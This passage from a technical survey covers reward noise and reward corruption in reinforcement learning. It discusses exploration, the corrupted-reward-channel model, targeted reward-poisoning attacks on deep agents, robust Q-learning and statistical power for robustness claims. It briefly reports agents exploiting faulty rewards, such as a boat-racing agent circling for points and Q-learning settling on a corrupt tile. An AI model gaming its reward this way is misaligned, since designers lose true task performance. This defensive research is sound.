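Whether noise can guide exploration depends on how long the agent keeps each random number. For example, an agent might explore a corridor of ten steps, each with a reward of −0.01, with a treasure just beyond the end. It has reached the tenth step once without finding the treasure, and now trains on its stored memory of that step 1,000 times, with Gaussian noise (σ = 1) added to the reward.

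If the agent draws fresh noise for every update, the noise largely averages out. The mean of 1,000 draws is typically about 0.03 away from zero, which is less than the total penalty of 0.1 for walking the corridor, so staying at the start looks best. An agent that chose between forward and back at random would take ten forward steps in a row only once in 1,024 attempts on average.

If the agent draws the noise once and stores it with the step, further training can't average it away. A draw of 1.2, discounted over nine steps with γ = 0.99, is worth about 1.1 at the start, or 1.0 after the cost of walking. The agent will therefore walk the whole corridor, and from there it can find the treasure.

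A single draw is just as likely to be negative, so these methods use an ensemble. In randomised value functions, which Osband and colleagues developed, each member of the ensemble has its own noise, and the agent follows one member for a whole episode. With ten members, there is an 82% chance that at least one has a draw above 1 for the tenth step. Each new visit adds another independent draw, so after 100 visits the average draw is typically only 0.1 from zero. The noise therefore attracts the agent to a place less as it gathers data there, but training repeatedly on old data does not reduce this effect.

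In RRP, Ma and colleagues store each random number with its step for SAC and shrink the noise as training goes on. For PPO, they draw new noise for each new step, and PPO discards it with the batch. PPO still improved, so stored noise can't fully explain the improvement.

When rewards are sparse, noise drawn anew at each step can accumulate in the policy even though it averages out in the value estimates. Until the agent finds its first reward, nothing corrects the random changes that the noise makes to the policy. If these changes are independent and equal in size, their total grows with the square root of their number, so 100 updates move the policy about ten times as far as one. This drift can make a robot keep moving in one direction for a while. Real rewards limit the drift once they arrive.

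Meng and colleagues add noise to bootstrapped DQN in a way that falls between fresh and stored noise. The network has nine output heads, each with its own value estimates, and the agent follows one head per episode. The method adds different noise to each head's target and redraws it at every update. Meng and colleagues argue that the heads' random starting points lose their influence after long training, because all heads learn from the same data and come to agree, but that redrawing the noise keeps the heads different.

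Each head changes slowly, so a difference created by noise can last for an episode, even though each noise draw is briefer. But the noise was small, with a standard deviation of 0.02 that grew slightly with the value estimates, and much of it would average out over many updates.

The results on 49 Atari games are mildly encouraging. After 200 million frames, the version with noise scored higher in 32 games and lower in 16. If noise made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. When the agents are compared by their best scores during training, the noisy version scored higher in 24 games, lower in 19 and the same in six. Each version was trained only once per game, so the differences in individual games can't be trusted. In Kung Fu Master, for instance, the final score was 2,800 without noise and 23,640 with it, while in Bank Heist it was 566 without noise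 and 0 with it.

### Drawing a whole reward function

In 2021, Tang and colleagues took the idea further in work on games with several agents. They drew whole reward functions at random instead of adding noise to individual rewards, then trained agents on each function and tested the resulting policies in the original game. Finally, they continued training the best of these policies on the true reward.

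A small hunting game shows why noise in the reward can help. Two hunters each choose between a stag and a hare. If both hunt the stag, each earns 4. If one hunts the stag and the other the hare, the stag hunter loses 10 and the hare hunter earns 3. If both hunt the hare, each earns 1.

If both hunters start by choosing at random, hunting the stag earns 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 10 = −3 on average, and hunting the hare earns 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. Both learn to hunt the hare and end up with 1 each. Zero-mean noise leaves these averages unchanged, so it is unlikely to lead them to hunt the stag.

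If a randomly drawn reward function turns the loss of 10 into a gain of 2, hunting the stag earns 3 on average, while hunting the hare still earns 2. Both hunters therefore learn to hunt the stag. When the true rewards are restored, neither has a reason to switch, because hunting the stag together earns each of them 4, and switching to the hare alone would earn 3. This method deliberately changes the ranking of the two actions, and the test in the original game removes policies that the change has misled, whereas training with ordinary reward noise includes no such test.

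### What would show a real benefit

The agent trained without reward noise needs as much tuning as the noisy one, including its learning rate and usual exploration settings. An experimenter who tries 90 noise settings should give the clean agent a similar number of trials, then compare the best version of each on new seeds, because the best score in a large search is usually partly due to luck. The number of new seeds needed depends on how widely the runs vary.

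The comparison should also include established exploration methods, because an agent that barely explores is easy to beat. In tasks with rewards of 1 or more per step, reward noise of about 0.001 is a useful control. It should have almost no effect on exploration, so any apparent gain from it shows how much scores can vary by chance.

Removing the noise late in training helps separate its effect on exploration from its other effects. If the noise led the agent to a better policy, the gain should remain when the agent trains on the true reward alone. If the score falls back, the noise was probably acting more like a lower learning rate. A record of the states the agent visited, like the one for Mountain Car, can show whether the noise changed its exploration.

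Another design removes the need to withdraw the noise. Khraishi and Okhrati describe a 2021 method by Sun and colleagues in which one policy explores and learns from noisy rewards, while a second policy learns only from the original rewards. The experimenter can then score the second policy, which benefits from any useful states the first one finds.

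## Random corruption compared with deliberate corruption

Agents can tolerate a good deal of reward noise if it is unrelated to their behaviour, but much rarer errors can mislead them if those errors depend on the state or the action.

Suppose action A always gives a reward of 1 and action B always gives 0.8. An agent tries each action 500 times, and in 15% of the 1,000 trials it observes a reward that is 1 too low. If these errors fall at random, about 75 of them affect each action. The averages drop to about 0.85 and 0.65, so A still leads by about 0.2. If an adversary instead places all 150 errors on A, its average drops to 0.7 while B's stays at 0.8, so the agent picks B even though the number and size of the errors are the same.

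Errors of this kind can't reverse the order of the two actions on average if they affect both equally often. Even if every observed reward were 1 too low, A would still lead by 0.2. If the errors affect only A, they reverse the order once they occur in just over 10% of all trials. After that, fewer errors are enough to keep the agent on B. If the agent then tries A in only 5% of its steps, errors in 30% of A's rewards affect only 1.5% of all rewards.

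### The corrupted-reward model

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, modelled state-dependent errors by adding a corruption function to the usual description of a task. In state s, the agent observes

r̂(s) = C_s(r(s)),

where r(s) is the true reward, between 0 and 1, and C_s can differ from state to state. In one of their examples, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and always shows the maximum. C_s is then 1 in the shower, whatever the true reward, and leaves the reward unchanged everywhere else. They measure an agent by its regret, the true reward it misses compared with the best policy for the task.

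Their no-free-lunch theorem shows that if any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest regret that any agent could suffer.

The proof pairs each task with a mirror task in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes to keep the observed rewards the same. The agent can't tell the two tasks apart, so it behaves identically in both. If it earns a true return of 90 over 100 steps in one task, it earns 10 in the other. Likewise, the robot can't tell whether the false reward is the high one in the shower or the lower one for baking cakes.

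### What the confusion matrix adds

The confusion-matrix methods avoid this result by assuming that flip rates are the same in every state. That assumption alone cannot rule out reversed rewards, such as those produced by flip rates above one half in CartPole. The agent must also be given the matrix, as in the convergence proof of Wang and colleagues, or treat the value it observes most often as the true one.

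If the flips depend on the state, the correction can fail. Suppose the rewards are 1 and -1, and a fault reverses every reward in a region where the agent spends 20% of its steps. The overall flip rate is 20%, so the surrogate rewards are 1.67 and -1.67. In the faulty region, an action with a true reward of 1 still receives -1.67. A reward estimator fails there too, because it learns the average observed reward, which is the true reward with its sign reversed.

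A reward that is corrupt in only a few states can still mislead an agent. Everitt and colleagues constructed tasks in which at most two states are corrupt, high rewards are common, and the agent can stay in any state. An agent that maximises the observed reward can still settle in a state with the lowest true reward. The same can happen to an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one, because it cannot tell from its data which states are corrupt.

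### One corrupt tile in a grid

They also tested Q-learning on a small grid with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. The grid had one, two or four goal tiles, each giving a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles gave 0.1. The table shows average rewards per step after a million steps, over 100 runs.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning, observed | Q-learning, true | Quantilising agent, true |
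|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.923 | 0.009 | 0.05 to 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.031 | 0.50 to 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.924 | 0.009 | 0.67 to 0.77 |

Only one of the grid's 25 tiles was corrupt, but Q-learning spent almost all its time there. Adding goal tiles did not help, because the corrupt tile always looked slightly better.

The quantilising agent explores the grid, then picks a random tile whose observed reward exceeds a threshold and stays on it. The ranges in the table cover three thresholds. With four goal tiles and one corrupt tile, a random pick earns 0.9 in four cases out of five, or 0.72 on average, which is close to the measured scores. The method gives up a little observed reward to avoid depending on a single tile, but it needs good states to outnumber corrupt ones. Individual runs vary widely because picking the corrupt tile earns nothing.

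### Equal budgets in Hopper

Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared random and targeted reward corruption in deep agents. They trained two variants of DQN on four small control tasks, including CartPole and Mountain Car, and trained DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Swimmer. Random corruption changed rewards regardless of state and action, while two targeted versions depended on what the agent did. All three had the same limits on the number of changed rewards, the size of each change and the total change per episode.

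In Hopper, training lasted 600,000 steps and each change had a size of 25. The scores below are true returns, averaged over ten runs. Without corruption, SAC scored 3,496 and TD3 3,502.

| Agent | Corruption | 0.1% of steps | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | random | 3,468 | 3,414 | 3,355 | 3,492 |
| SAC | targeted, version 1 | 3,463 | 3,335 | 2,220 | 55 |
| SAC | targeted, version 2 | 3,397 | 3,489 | 2,224 | 2,901 |
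| TD3 | random | 3,580 | 3,524 | 3,482 | 3,021 |
| TD3 | targeted, version 1 | 3,443 | 2,845 | 159 | 23 |
| TD3 | targeted, version 2 | 3,452 | 3,072 | 963 | 1,501 |

Randomly corrupting 2% of rewards did not lower SAC's score, but one of the targeted versions reduced it to almost nothing. Mean squared error does not distinguish these cases, because changing 2% of rewards by 25 gives an error of 12.5 whether the changes are random or targeted. Gaussian noise with σ = 3.5 gives about the same error.

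Each score is for the best policy the agent reached during training, so a score of 55 means that SAC never found a good one. Under version 2, both agents scored higher at 2% than at 1%, which may be partly due to chance because the runs varied a lot. Across the other tasks, random corruption was usually the least harmful of the three. Targeted corruption sometimes failed, as it did against a DQN variant in LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft.

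Xu and colleagues also tested reversing the sign of the reward on up to 1% of steps, with no limit on the size of each change.

| Task and agent | Clean | Random | Sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, SAC | 3,496 | 3,355 | 3,521 |
| Hopper, TD3 | 3,502 | 3,482 | 3,157 |
| HalfCheetah, DDPG | 9,341 | 6,622 | 7,463 |
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 9,610 | 7,694 | 7,603 |

Reversing the sign of rewards did about as much harm as corrupting them at random. Reversing every reward throughout training would make the worst policy look best, but that would take 100 times the corruption budget used here. The reversals probably also came too early to do much harm, because the method changes every reward until the budget runs out, which would place all the reversals in the first 6,000 steps. Pessimistic agents that learn from fixed datasets sometimes do well even when every reward is reversed, but the agents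 here gathered their own data.

Even random corruption lowered DDPG's score by 29% in HalfCheetah. Each change there shifted a reward by 42, so changing 1% of rewards produced the same mean squared error as Gaussian noise with σ = 4.2.

### Exploration and reversed goal rewards

Whether an agent recovers from false rewards depends partly on how it explores. In *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards*, Majadas, García and Fernández (2021) trained SARSA on 50 grids of 20 by 20 cells. Goals 20 to 25 steps from the start gave rewards of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and every other reward was 0. With probability p, the agent observed a goal's reward with its sign reversed.

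In one set of runs, each agent explored at a fixed rate, and the reversals began after 1,000 episodes, when the agent had already learned a route. At p = 0.3, performance dropped sharply at every exploration rate. Agents that took random actions at a low rate partly recovered, but an agent that never explored did not. Agents that chose actions by softmax, which favours actions with higher estimates, did not recover either. Above p = 0.4, all the learned policies failed.

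In another set of experiments, exploration fell steadily from 100% to zero over 5,000 episodes. Even when the reversals began in the first episode, the agent did almost as well as it did without them if p was below 0.3. At 0.3 and 0.4, its policy got worse once exploration had become rare, and at 0.5 and above it failed throughout.

The average observed reward for a goal is (1 − 2p)r, which is still positive at p = 0.3, so the average alone should not drive the agent away from goals. The step size may explain the failures. Majadas and colleagues used a step size of 0.125, and at p = 0.3 the estimate for a goal worth 1 fluctuates around 0.4. Three reversed rewards in a row can push it below zero. The agent then prefers moves that earn nothing and stops visiting the goal until random exploration brings it back, much as in the boring areas trap.

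This would also explain why it took fewer reversals in total to ruin a policy when the reversal rate was higher. At p = 0.3, it took more than 1,000 reversals to ruin the policies with the highest exploration rates. At p = 0.7, fewer than 400 were enough for every agent that still followed a learned policy, and it took about half as many when every goal reward was reversed.

### Guarantees for errors at random times

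Some newer versions of Q-learning tolerate arbitrarily large reward errors if the errors are rare for every action. Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, assume that each reward has the same probability ε of being replaced by any number. An adversary can choose the number based on the state and action, but can't choose when a reward is replaced.

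Ordinary averaging fails under this model. If an action's true reward is 1 and 1% of its observed rewards are -1,000,000, the average is about -10,000. Maity and Mitra's agent uses a trimmed mean instead. It sets a lower and an upper cutoff from half of the action's stored rewards, moves any values in the other half that fall outside the cutoffs to the nearest one, and then averages that second half.

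With enough data, the remaining error in the agent's value estimates grows with √ε, where ε is the fraction of the data that is corrupted. Provably, no method can avoid an error of this order, because rare genuine rewards can look like corruption. Suppose an action usually gives a reward of 0, but the agent observes 10 in 1% of cases. The action's average reward is 0.1 if the 10s are genuine and 0 if they are false. The agent cannot tell which is true from the observed rewards, and the two averages differ by 0.1, which equals √ε when ε is 0.01.

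The 2025 guarantee allowed much larger errors when the agent rarely tried some actions. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, removed this dependence by collecting a large batch of data before each update. In a grid world with 100 states, they replaced between 0.1% and 1% of rewards with -1,000,000 and the same share of observed next states with random ones. The new method's value estimates stayed close to the correct ones, but ordinary Q-learning's did not. The test used γ = 0.5, which keeps errors from spreading far. The guaranteed limit on the error from false rewards grows as 1/(1 − γ), so it would be 50 times as large at γ = 0.99.

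These guarantees do not cover a sensor that is always wrong in one place. If the sensor corrupts only 1% of all rewards, but these include every reward in one state, the trimmed mean for that state is computed entirely from false values. *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (2024) allows an adversary to choose which rewards to corrupt, but its learner receives a set of rewards at each step, one for every state and action, and the adversary can corrupt at most a fraction ε of these sets. At most a fraction ε of the rewards for any one state and action can therefore be false.

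### Tasks and defences under targeted errors

The task also affects whether targeted corruption can succeed with a small total change to the rewards. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which rewards and transitions are linear in a set of features. They derived a test for whether an adversary can make an agent follow a chosen policy with a total reward change that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If a task fails the test, the total change must grow at least in proportion to the number of episodes, even against an agent with no special defence.

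They applied the test to learned linear approximations of HalfCheetah, Mountain Car and Pendulum, with 100 approximations in each category and up to 20,000 training episodes. The table shows how often the agent's final behaviour matched the prediction.

| Task | Predicted vulnerable, corruption succeeded | Predicted robust, corruption failed |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 91% |
| Mountain Car | 98% | 88% |
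| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The same task could fall into either category because the learned approximation differed between runs. The results therefore show that the test predicts outcomes well for a given approximation, not that HalfCheetah itself is safe or vulnerable.

Another possible defence is to train the agent against corruption. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, trained a network to infer good actions from a record of earlier actions and rewards, while training a population of adversaries to lower the network's true reward by corrupting the rewards it observed. In bandit tasks with a learned adversary, the network did significantly better than standard algorithms and algorithms designed for contaminated rewards. It also coped with adversaries that adapted to it and with tasks that have several states.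 Such training teaches the network which kinds of corruption to expect, so it may not protect against very different errors.

### A faulty sensor in one region

A sensor fault can do the same damage as deliberate corruption because the agent seeks out places where the error raises its measured reward. Suppose a sensor reads 0.4 too high in one corner that makes up 2% of a room. For an agent that wanders evenly through the room, the average error is only 0.008 per step. But if the true reward is 0.5 in the corner and at most 0.7 elsewhere, the corner appears to give 0.9, so a successful learner will stay there and the average error will be 0.4 per step.

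The same thing can happen with an ordinary game score. Everitt and colleagues cite a boat-racing game in which an agent circled in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets. It lost every race but scored about 20% more than a winning strategy would have.

If the readings are too low instead, the agent avoids the region and loses whatever true reward it could have earned there. The loss is small if equally good rewards are available elsewhere, but large if the region contains the only goal or the only route to it. The agent also has little reason to return, so it may never discover that the sensor has been repaired.

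An agent cannot detect a constant error by collecting more data from the same sensor, but it can by using an independent source. Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent can learn the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward either from a place known to be reliable or from more than 2q places, where q is the maximum number of faulty ones. If at most one camera is faulty, for example, three cameras that view the same spot are enough, because the two working ones will agree. A single sensor that reports only on the agent's current position provides no second reading to compare.

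A noise test that perturbs all steps at the same rate will miss this weakness. An experimenter can look for it by adding a constant error to the reward in one region at a time, retraining the agent, and recording the lowest true return. The regions should include some that the original agent rarely visits, because rewards that are too high there can lead a newly trained agent to visit them.

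## How many training runs a robustness claim needs

Retraining an agent with a different seed can change its score as much as moderate reward noise does. The seed determines the network's starting weights, the agent's random actions and the order in which it replays stored steps. If one agent happens to win a few early points in Pong and an identical agent wins none, only the first has successes to learn from. The two then play differently and collect different data, so a small initial difference can keep growing.

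Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, and the two learning curves differed significantly. There are 126 ways to make this split, and about six would look significant at the 5% level by chance. The example shows that five runs can mislead, but not how often they do. Henderson also co-wrote the noise study by Romoff and colleagues, which cites this work as its reason for using several seeds.

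### The smallest drop an experiment can detect

A power calculation gives the number of runs needed to detect a drop of a given size. Let s be the standard deviation of scores across runs and d the drop to be detected. For a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time and detects a real drop 80% of the time, each condition needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/d)²

runs. If s is 30% of the mean score and d is 20%, then n = 2 × 7.84 × 2.25, or about 36 runs with clean rewards and 36 with noisy ones. Halving the drop to be detected quadruples the number of runs.

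By this formula, three runs per condition can detect only drops of about 69% or more. The real threshold is higher, because the formula assumes s is known, and three runs give a very poor estimate of it. The table's figures are based on a t-test, which allows for this uncertainty, with s again at 30% of the mean.

| Runs per condition | Smallest drop detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| 3 | 92% |
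| 5 | 61% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 27% |
| 36 | 20% |
| 50 | 17% |

A spread of 30% is realistic for PPO. Multiplying Chen and colleagues' standard errors by the square root of the number of runs gives the standard deviations. With Gaussian reward noise, these are 36% to 43% of the mean score in HalfCheetah, 23% to 37% in Walker2d and 13% to 21% in Hopper.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) applied this kind of calculation to deep agents in *How Many Random Seeds?* They recommend Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, and at least 20 pilot runs to estimate those spreads. They also advise using more runs than the formula gives, because scores rarely follow the bell curve it assumes. When an experiment makes many comparisons, they recommend a significance level below 5%.

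Testing each trained agent more often does not replace additional training runs. Suppose scores vary by 30% between training runs and by another 30% between test episodes of the same agent. With five training runs and 100 test episodes each, the average has a standard error of 13.5%, and unlimited test episodes would only reduce it to 13.4%. The 100 tests that Ma and colleagues report for their final models therefore add little to the evidence from their five training runs.

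### Averages that hide failed runs

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues trained agents 100 times on each of 26 Atari games. They showed that many published comparisons, usually based on ten runs or fewer, were too uncertain to rank the agents.

The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It is less sensitive to a few extreme scores than the mean is, and it uses more of the data than the median does.

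A bootstrap interval shows how uncertain an average is. The experimenter draws scores at random from the existing runs, allowing repeats, until the new sample is as large as the original, and computes its average. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of these averages form the interval. With several games, the experimenter resamples each game's runs separately and then combines them. For a single game with three runs, only ten different samples are possible, and the interval tends to be too narrow.

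A performance profile shows what share of runs scored above each threshold. It is especially useful for noise experiments because the interquartile mean can hide important failures. Suppose eight runs without noise all score 2,700, and with noise six still score 2,700 but two score 0. The mean falls to 2,025, but the interquartile mean stays at 2,700. The performance profile shows that the share of runs above 2,000 fell from 100% to 75%.

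### Why "no significant drop" does not show tolerance

If noise lowers an agent's score by 20%, an experiment with three runs per condition and a spread of 30% will detect the drop only about one time in ten. The other nine times, the researcher could truthfully report no significant drop, so an experiment this small would make almost any agent look tolerant of moderate noise.

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the loss is at least as large as a chosen limit, and the data have to rule that out. The experimenter first sets the limit at the largest loss that would still count as tolerance, for example 20% of the clean agent's lead over random play. A full equivalence test also has to rule out a large gain, but a claim of tolerance needs only the test for a loss, which statisticians call a non-inferiority test.

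The experimenter adds 1.645 standard errors to the measured loss, and the agent passes at the 5% level if the result is below the chosen limit. With a spread of 30% and no real loss, an experiment needs about 28 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of passing with a limit of 20%, and about 111 with a limit of 10%.

The results of Chen and colleagues allow a rough version of this test for PPO. The table gives the largest loss their data do not rule out, as a share of the lead over random play that PPO has when trained on clean rewards. The calculation assumes that there were as many clean runs as noisy ones and that their scores varied as much. The random-play scores come from Romoff and colleagues.

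| Task | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4% | 19% | 23% |
| Walker2d | 16% | 23% | 30% |
| Reacher | 13% | 20% | 17% |
| Hopper | no loss | no loss | no loss |

With a limit of 20% on the loss, PPO passes in all four tasks at σ = 1. At σ = 2, its measured loss in HalfCheetah is 6%, but it does not pass because the runs vary too much to rule out a loss of 23%. In Reacher, the loss at σ = 2 would be significant in an ordinary test, but it is small enough for PPO to pass.

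### Which published results hold up

Romoff and colleagues used ten seeds for MuJoCo and three for Atari, and their tables list averages without a measure of spread. Their largest effects are still convincing. In Breakout, A2C lost 97% of its score at σ = 0.4, and three runs should be enough to detect a drop that large. A collapse is also easier to recognise when noise reduces every run to the level of random play, because the scores of the noisy runs then hardly vary.

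The smaller effects are much less certain. In Space Invaders, A2C scored 14% less at σ = 0.1 than without noise, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance with three runs. In HalfCheetah, PPO scored 30% less at the same noise level. If the PPO runs varied as much as those of Chen and colleagues, the drop is about 1.9 standard errors, slightly too small to be significant with ten runs.

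Taken together, however, the tasks provide strong evidence that noise at σ = 0.1 generally lowers scores, though not a precise estimate of the loss in each game. The average score fell in all four MuJoCo tasks and all six Atari games. If the noise had no effect and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall only once in 1,024 experiments.

Agents that predict rewards only as a side task did about as well overall as the plain agents, but which group did better changed from one noise level to the next. This is another sign of how much chance affects the results.

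| Task | Noise level | Plain agent | With side task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | σ = 0.1 | 619 | 963 |
| Seaquest | σ = 0.2 | 786 | 352 |
| Hopper | σ = 0.2 | 1,171 | 1,688 |
| Hopper | σ = 0.3 | 1,420 | 1,184 |

It is hard to see why the side task would help in Seaquest at one noise level and do much harm at the next. Differences of several hundred points in these two tasks are therefore weak evidence about any method. This applies to the reward estimator's apparent 28% loss in Seaquest without noise.

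Wang and colleagues used three runs for most of their experiments and ten for their CartPole learning curves. DQN's improvement in CartPole at ω = 0.7, from 17 to 186 points out of 200, is far too large to be luck, but the gain from 173 to 187 at ω = 0.3 could be luck. In later CartPole experiments by Chen and colleagues, the standard deviation across DQN runs was about 180 points out of 500. If scores in the 200-point version vary in proportion, two averages of ten runs typically differ by about 30 points by chance.

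The gain in Carnival is the best supported of Wang and colleagues' Atari results, because surrogate rewards at least tripled the score at every noise level, whether the confusion matrix was known or estimated.

Chen and colleagues used 50 seeds for flipped rewards and 20 for continuous noise. With ten bins and half of the rewards moved, their critic raised PPO's score in HalfCheetah from 948 to 2,279, a gain of about eight standard errors. They also counted the settings in which each method scored best or within 5% of the best. In HalfCheetah, 5% is about 125 points, less than one standard error of the difference between two methods, so a single win or tie there is weak evidence. But their critic met this standard in 44 of 48 settings, against 11 for the best alternative, and such chance differences can't explain a gap that large.

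PPO's higher score in Hopper with noisy rewards also looks like a real difference. The gain at σ = 1 is about 580 points, which is more than three standard errors even with only 20 clean runs and the largest spread measured in Hopper under Gaussian noise. The clean runs are therefore less likely to have been unlucky than to have used settings that suit exact rewards poorly, though better exploration with noisy rewards could also explain the gain.

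### Whether noise makes runs differ more

If reward noise makes some runs fail and leaves others unharmed, the spread between runs should grow. The standard errors that Chen and colleagues report grow in some tasks but not in others. The table compares the weakest and strongest noise they tested, using ten bins for the two MuJoCo tasks.

| Agent and task | Share of rewards perturbed | Average score | Standard deviation across runs |
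|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, Pendulum | 30% to 90% | -157 to -786 | 25 to 444 |
| PPO, Reacher | 10% to 70% | -17 to -74 | 7 to 42 |
| DQN, CartPole | 10% to 40% | 394 to 252 | 184 to 170 |
| PPO, HalfCheetah | 10% to 70% | 2,522 to 102 | 932 to 621 |

In Pendulum, a good policy scores about -150 and can hardly do better, so almost all the extra variation comes from bad runs. With 70% of rewards moved, the average was -323 and the standard deviation was 243. Both figures would be almost the same if two thirds of the runs had scored -150 and the rest about -660. The average could therefore be a score that hardly any run achieved.

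In HalfCheetah, the spread shrank in absolute terms because strong noise held back most runs, but it grew from 37% of the average score at the weakest noise to 82% with half of the rewards moved. An experimenter who measures the spread only in clean runs and assumes the same percentage under noise will therefore plan too few noisy runs.

The evidence for Gaussian noise is weaker. PPO's standard deviation rose in Hopper from about 360 at σ = 1 to 570 at σ = 2, but fell slightly in HalfCheetah. A standard deviation estimated from 20 runs is typically off by about 16%, and the increase in Hopper is not quite statistically significant.

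When noise does increase the spread of results, the noisy condition should get more of the runs. For a fixed total, the difference between two averages is estimated most precisely when the number of runs in each condition is proportional to that condition's standard deviation. If noise doubles the standard deviation, two thirds of the runs should have noisy rewards. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) also recommends tolerance intervals, which estimate the range that contains a given share of runs, such as 90%. This range is more useful than a precise average to someone who can train only one agent.

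### Gains over a baseline that learned almost nothing

Percentage gains can be enormous even when an agent still plays badly. Romoff and colleagues report a gain of 1,883% for the reward estimator in Pong at σ = 0.3. They calculate gains as

(score with estimator − best baseline) / |best baseline − random play|.

The estimator raised the score from -20.4 to -15.1, and random play scores -20.7. The percentage gain is calculated by dividing the improvement by the baseline's lead over random play, which is only about 0.3 points. If the baseline had scored -20.2 instead, the gain would have been about 1,000%. The improvement is 17% of the clean agent's lead over random play, which is about 31 points.

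Even this smaller figure may come from one lucky run. If two of the three runs had scored -20.4 and the third -4.4, their average would be -15.1. At σ = 0.2 and σ = 0.4, the estimator scored almost the same as the best baseline in Pong, which makes a lucky run more plausible.

Averaging the percentages over tasks makes the problem worse. At σ = 0.3, Pong accounts for almost half of the average Atari gain of 685%. For MuJoCo with 40% of rewards replaced, HalfCheetah accounts for 92% of the average gain of 557%, while the other three tasks average 62%. The best baseline on HalfCheetah scored -305, which is 33 points below random play at -272. The formula divides by the absolute value of this difference, as if the baseline had beaten random play by 33 points, and the reported gain is 2,044%.

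The reported gains from surrogate rewards also changed between versions of the same paper. In the first version, Wang and colleagues reported average gains of 67.5% and 46.7% on five Atari games, with error rates of 10% and 30%. In the version published in 2020, the gains are 84.6% and 80.8%. Changes this large show that such figures should not be treated as fixed properties of the method.

The choice of average matters just as much, because different ways of combining the published scores at the 30% error rate give very different gains.

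| Way of combining the five games | Gain with estimated matrix |
|---|---|
| Sum the scores, then compare | 81% |
| Average the five percentage gains | 108% |
| Take the median game | 43% |
| Sum the scores without Carnival | 29% |

The share of the clean lead that remains under noise is more stable, because its denominator is large whenever the clean agent has learned the task. It also makes collapses easy to compare. An agent whose share rises from 1% to 3% has improved by 200%, but it has still lost 97% of the lead.

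### Settings chosen for clean rewards

Most noise experiments keep settings chosen for clean rewards, so their results understate how much noise a retuned agent could tolerate. In the Q-learning example with σ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, doubling the noise would double the typical error of 0.23, but reducing the step size to 0.025 would bring it back down. The agent would then learn about four times as slowly, so retuning increases noise tolerance only if the agent has enough training time.

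In their Atari experiments, Romoff and colleagues left A2C at its standard settings but tuned the reward estimator's learning rate, testing five values on Pong and using the chosen one in all the other games. This gave the estimator a small advantage, though it can hardly explain gains as large as the one in Breakout. Their results show how much noise harms A2C at its standard settings, but they don't establish how much noise other versions of A2C can tolerate.

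Tuning can also create false gains, even in a search much smaller than Khraishi and Okhrati's 90 noise settings. With three runs per setting and a spread of 30%, the top-scoring of five equally good settings will appear about 20% better than it really is.

Researchers can separate the two questions by reporting two curves, one for an agent that keeps the clean settings at every noise level and one for an agent retuned at each level, with the same number of trials for every method. They should select the retuned agent by its observed reward, since the true reward would be unknown outside an experiment. Chen and colleagues raise this problem for the scaling factor of the surrogate reward, which an experimenter cannot tune without the true rewards.

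Selecting settings by observed reward does little harm when the noise has zero mean. In HalfCheetah, noise of σ = 1 changes the return of a 1,000-step episode by only about 32 points, while trained agents score in the thousands. In CartPole with 70% of rewards flipped, however, this method would select the settings with which the agent drops the pole fastest.
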